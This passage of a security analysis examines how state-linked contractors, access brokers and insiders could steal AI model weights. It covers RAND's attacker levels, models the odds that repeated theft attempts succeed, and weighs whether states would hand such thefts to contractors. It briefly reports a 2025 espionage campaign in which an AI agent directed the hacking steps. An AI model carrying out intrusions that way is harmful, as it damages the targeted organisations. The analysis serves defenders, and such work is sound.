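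If contractors do pass on access in this way, the people who break in and the people who steal may have different employers and skills. A developer that catches a fairly clumsy intruder may therefore face a more skilled one next.

### Suppliers, brokers and job applicants

Anthropic has also had trouble with suppliers, though with no reported state involvement. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few people working for data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its systems. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, until Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026 and closed it the same day. Nobody took any weights. A stolen key is a much smaller loss than a stolen model, because the developer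 can cancel the key.

Criminals also sell access to technology companies' systems. CrowdStrike (2026) found that brokers advertised access to 277 of these companies in the year to March 2026, nearly 30 percent more than before. A contractor could buy such access instead of breaking in. Espionage groups can also sell access to criminals, as the Iranian group Pioneer Kitten did with ransomware gangs.

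North Korea tries to get its people hired by technology companies. CrowdStrike attributes 47 percent of state-sponsored "hands-on-keyboard" (manually conducted) operations against these companies to a single North Korean group that applies for jobs under false identities. CrowdStrike thinks the group mainly wants money for the government, but an employee of an AI company could still have access that an outside hacker would need months to gain.

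CrowdStrike also attributes more than 58 percent of state-sponsored targeted intrusions at technology companies to groups linked to China. This must be a different measure from the hands-on-keyboard figure, since the two shares add up to more than 100 percent. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that CrowdStrike did not identify the companies, so the figures don't show how many victims develop AI. CrowdStrike says only that AI capabilities are "likely" to be a high-value target for China, which it infers from the government's priorities.

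### The attackers that developers plan for

The most widely used scale for the security of model weights comes from RAND, an American research institute. Sarah A's *The AI in APT* recounts that in 2024 RAND listed 38 ways to reach a model's weights, in nine groups, and considered what resources each would require. RAND also defined five levels of attacker. A developer reaches a security level if it can probably stop attackers of that level.

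| Level | Type of attacker | Approximate size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person for several days, with $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks, with $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced people for several months, with $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency on a standard operation | 100 people for a year, with $10 million |
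| 5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people for years, with $1 billion |

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both at or just below level 3. Reuters could not verify the report, according to The Jerusalem Post. If the report is right, the companies can keep out most criminals but can't rely on keeping out a capable state.

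*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's objection that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair, since outsiders may miss defences that a company keeps secret, though they may also miss weaknesses. But Anthropic had published a similar view itself in an August 2026 risk report. It described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who use new chains of zero-days, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and added that no leading developer could stop them.

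Critics think the companies should have done more by now. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that level 3 is "well below" what a developer needs against China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that the companies' security spending does not match their statements about the risks, and that the government should require more.

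### Contractors between levels 3 and 4

RAND's levels depend on the people, time and money behind an operation as well as on the type of attacker. They therefore suit the cases above better than the common summary that level 3 stops criminals and level 4 stops states. Many of the hackers in those cases were both criminals and state hackers, or worked for a state without having its resources.

By that standard, most of i-Soon's work belongs at level 3 or lower, because the company had few capable intruders and its alleged phishing of American federal agencies failed. Calling such a company a "state actor" overstates its ability, and a developer might wrongly conclude that ordinary defences are useless against it.

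Xu Zewei and Zhang Yu, the contractors charged over Hafnium's attacks, were much closer to level 4. They allegedly knew of unpublished flaws in Microsoft's email software and took instructions from intelligence officers on what to look for. A developer that judged them by the small size of their companies would have underestimated them.

Contractors may also get some kinds of state support without others. A contractor may have protection from arrest but little money, or a secret software flaw from a police bureau but few people who can use it. APT41's hackers apparently thought they were safe from the Chinese police, which would have let them keep trying after failures that might have sent other criminals to prison. RAND's levels describe one operation at a time, so they don't capture how often the same hackers can try again.

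A contractor's capability can also change quickly. i-Soon's founders described police bureaus passing half-finished zero-days to companies to complete. AI may now be another source of zero-days. Anthropic (2026) describes state hackers who have automated much of their work with AI, and CyberScoop quotes its finding that one AI workflow produced "more than a dozen possible zero day findings in a single month". Some of these may have been useless. But if small teams can find such flaws with few resources, a developer can no longer assume that only large state agencies will attack with them, and Anthropic's "out of scope" category will cover more attackers.

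Ransomware and data theft can be parts of the same attack. According to the US Treasury, the firewall attack by the Chinese contractor Sichuan Silence was meant to steal data and also involved an attempt to infect victims with ransomware. A developer that finds ransomware on its network and treats it as an ordinary crime may restore its files and move on without noticing a theft. It should first check whether anyone has read or copied its model weights. This applies even if the attacker turns out to be a criminal, because a criminal could sell the weights to a state.

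### Twenty attempts at 3 percent each

A state that buys from many companies may end up with several teams trying to break into the same developer, perhaps without knowing about one another. Repeated attempts matter because each one is another chance to get in.

Suppose 20 teams each make one attempt to steal a developer's weights, and the developer has a 97 percent chance of stopping each attempt, regardless of how the others turn out. The chance that it stops all 20 is 0.97^20, or about 54 percent, so the chance that at least one team succeeds is about 46 percent.

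If the developer detects every failed attempt, learns how it worked, and improves its defences enough to halve the next team's chance, the chances are 3 percent, 1.5 percent, 0.75 percent and so on. They add up to less than 6 percent however many teams try, and the chance that at least one of the 20 teams succeeds is about 6 percent. The table also gives results for less tidy assumptions.

| What happens after a failed attempt | Chance that at least one team succeeds |
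|---|---|
| Nobody notices, and nothing changes | 46% |
| The developer detects half of the failures, and each detection halves the next team's chance | 11% |
| The developer detects every failure, and each detection halves the next team's chance | 6% |
| The same, but no team's chance can fall below 1% | 20% |
| Nobody notices, and each failure raises the next team's chance by a tenth | 84% |

Detecting only half of the failures provides most of the benefit. A loud contractor's failure is therefore useful to the developer, because it reveals a method before a better team tries it. Failures by quiet contractors are more dangerous, since only the hackers might learn from them. The last row shows what could happen if the hackers pass on what they learn, as those who share tools and sell access sometimes do.

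The 20 percent figure shows that warnings have limits. A developer can block a server or fix a flaw after an attempt, but it will always need some employees and suppliers who have access to its systems. Blocking also does little if the attacker can easily replace what was blocked. Anthropic has this problem with distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of another company's model. Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned accounts used for this, others replaced them within hours, and that one network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at a time.

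Sharing warnings matters because the teams may not all attack the same company. Suppose the 20 teams split evenly among four developers, each of which detects every failure. If the developers don't share what they learn, the chance that at least one loses its weights is about 21 percent. If every warning helps all four, and the attacks come one after another, the chance falls to about 6 percent. A small example of such sharing came in 2024, when OpenAI received an outside tip that its staff were targets.

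The developer also needs time to respond between attempts. If all 20 teams attack in the same week, the developer has little chance to learn from the early failures, and the result moves back toward 46 percent. Fast AI tools such as Artex shorten that time. Dakota Cary, who studies Chinese hacking, said that China's security services are "often some of the first hackers" to adopt a better tool, according to Constantin.

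The teams would probably be less independent than the calculation assumes. Chinese contractors share malware, buy flaws from the same sellers and sometimes use the same servers. In the extreme case, all 20 teams depend on one flaw that has a 3 percent chance of working. The chance that anyone succeeds is then 3 percent, but if the flaw works, all 20 teams get in. On average, 0.6 teams succeed whether they share the flaw or work independently. Shared methods make a theft less likely, but if one happens, many more teams get the weights.

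All of these figures concern failed attempts. A successful theft gives the developer much less time to act. Copying one terabyte of data takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second and about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. A contractor's noise helps the developer only if someone notices it before the copying is complete.

### Would a state leave model weights to contractors?

A state that badly wanted a particular model would have good reason to use its own officers, or at least its most trusted contractors. A careless team's failed attempt would warn the developer and could ruin a better team's chances. China's practice of reserving its riskiest operations for the military only partly supports this view, because stealing weights is closer to the long-running espionage that China leaves to the MSS and contractors.

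Secrecy after the theft is another reason. A government might want to use a stolen model without the developer knowing, but a contractor could keep a copy and sell it again. Zhou Shuai, the broker who sold Yin Kecheng's stolen data, allegedly had customers with no connection to the Chinese government. Contractors can also suffer leaks, as i-Soon did when its chat messages became public.

Ordinary contractors may also have little interest in such a difficult target. If a serious attempt cost $500,000 and had a 3 percent chance of success, a company paid only for results would have to charge about $17 million for the weights to break even on average. That is more than 200 times the highest price i-Soon allegedly charged for a mailbox. A city police bureau probably couldn't afford that. A state might consider it a bargain compared with training a leading model, but somebody senior would have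 to approve it.

On the other hand, Chinese agencies have already trusted contractors with valuable targets. The Shanghai State Security Bureau allegedly used Xu to steal COVID-19 research early in the pandemic. US officials link Yin, who began as a freelancer, to the Treasury breach. If the best available hackers work for private companies, a state that uses only its own officers may end up with a weaker team.

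The state may also not be the one that decides to target an AI developer. Speculative hackers pick their own targets, and they may expect a model's weights to sell for far more than a legislator's emails. Many separate bureaus could order a theft without asking Beijing, and private companies might also be buyers. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, of distilling its models since February 2026. That suggests commercial demand for American models' abilities, but it doesn't show that any of these companies would buy stolen weights. Distillation may reduce demand for stolen weights, because it gives a company some of a model's abilities without a break-in.

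The arguments for using officers are strongest for a planned, top-priority operation against one developer, and much weaker for the preliminary work, such as collecting employees' names, stealing passwords or getting into a supplier. Contractors already do this sort of work, and a state can hand their results to a more careful team. A developer will probably face contractors at some stage of an attack, even if officers carry out the theft itself.

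### What a crude attempt reveals about the sponsor

The emails to OpenAI's staff used simple malware, but the hackers had chosen their targets carefully. Proofpoint points out that hackers running highly targeted campaigns may still rely on common tools to get in. A state team has little reason to use a zero-day on someone who might open an attachment, and it loses little if a common tool fails. AI developers therefore can't judge a sponsor's full ability from a crude first attempt.

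The number of techniques used in an attack is also a poor guide to its risk. Anthropic gave the Chinese espionage campaign it disrupted in 2025 the maximum risk score of 100, although the hackers used about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers. Anthropic thought the campaign stood out because an AI agent was directing the steps. It reported that the targets included large technology companies.

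Crude methods are also weak evidence of who employs the hackers. Suppose, using invented figures, that contractors begin with simple phishing 80 percent of the time and state officers 60 percent of the time, and that a developer initially thinks the two equally likely. After a simple phishing email, the probability that a contractor sent it rises from 50 percent to only 57 percent (0.8 ÷ 1.4). The evidence will be weak whenever both groups often use the same method. An ordinary criminal could also have sent the email.

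A failed attempt can reveal more about what the hackers know and want. SweetSpecter had the personal email addresses of some OpenAI employees and asked about technical staff, so the company could warn those people and watch their accounts. This evidence has limits, though. Proofpoint found that almost all the addresses in the SugarGh0st campaigns were publicly available, so the hackers did not need a source inside the company to find them.
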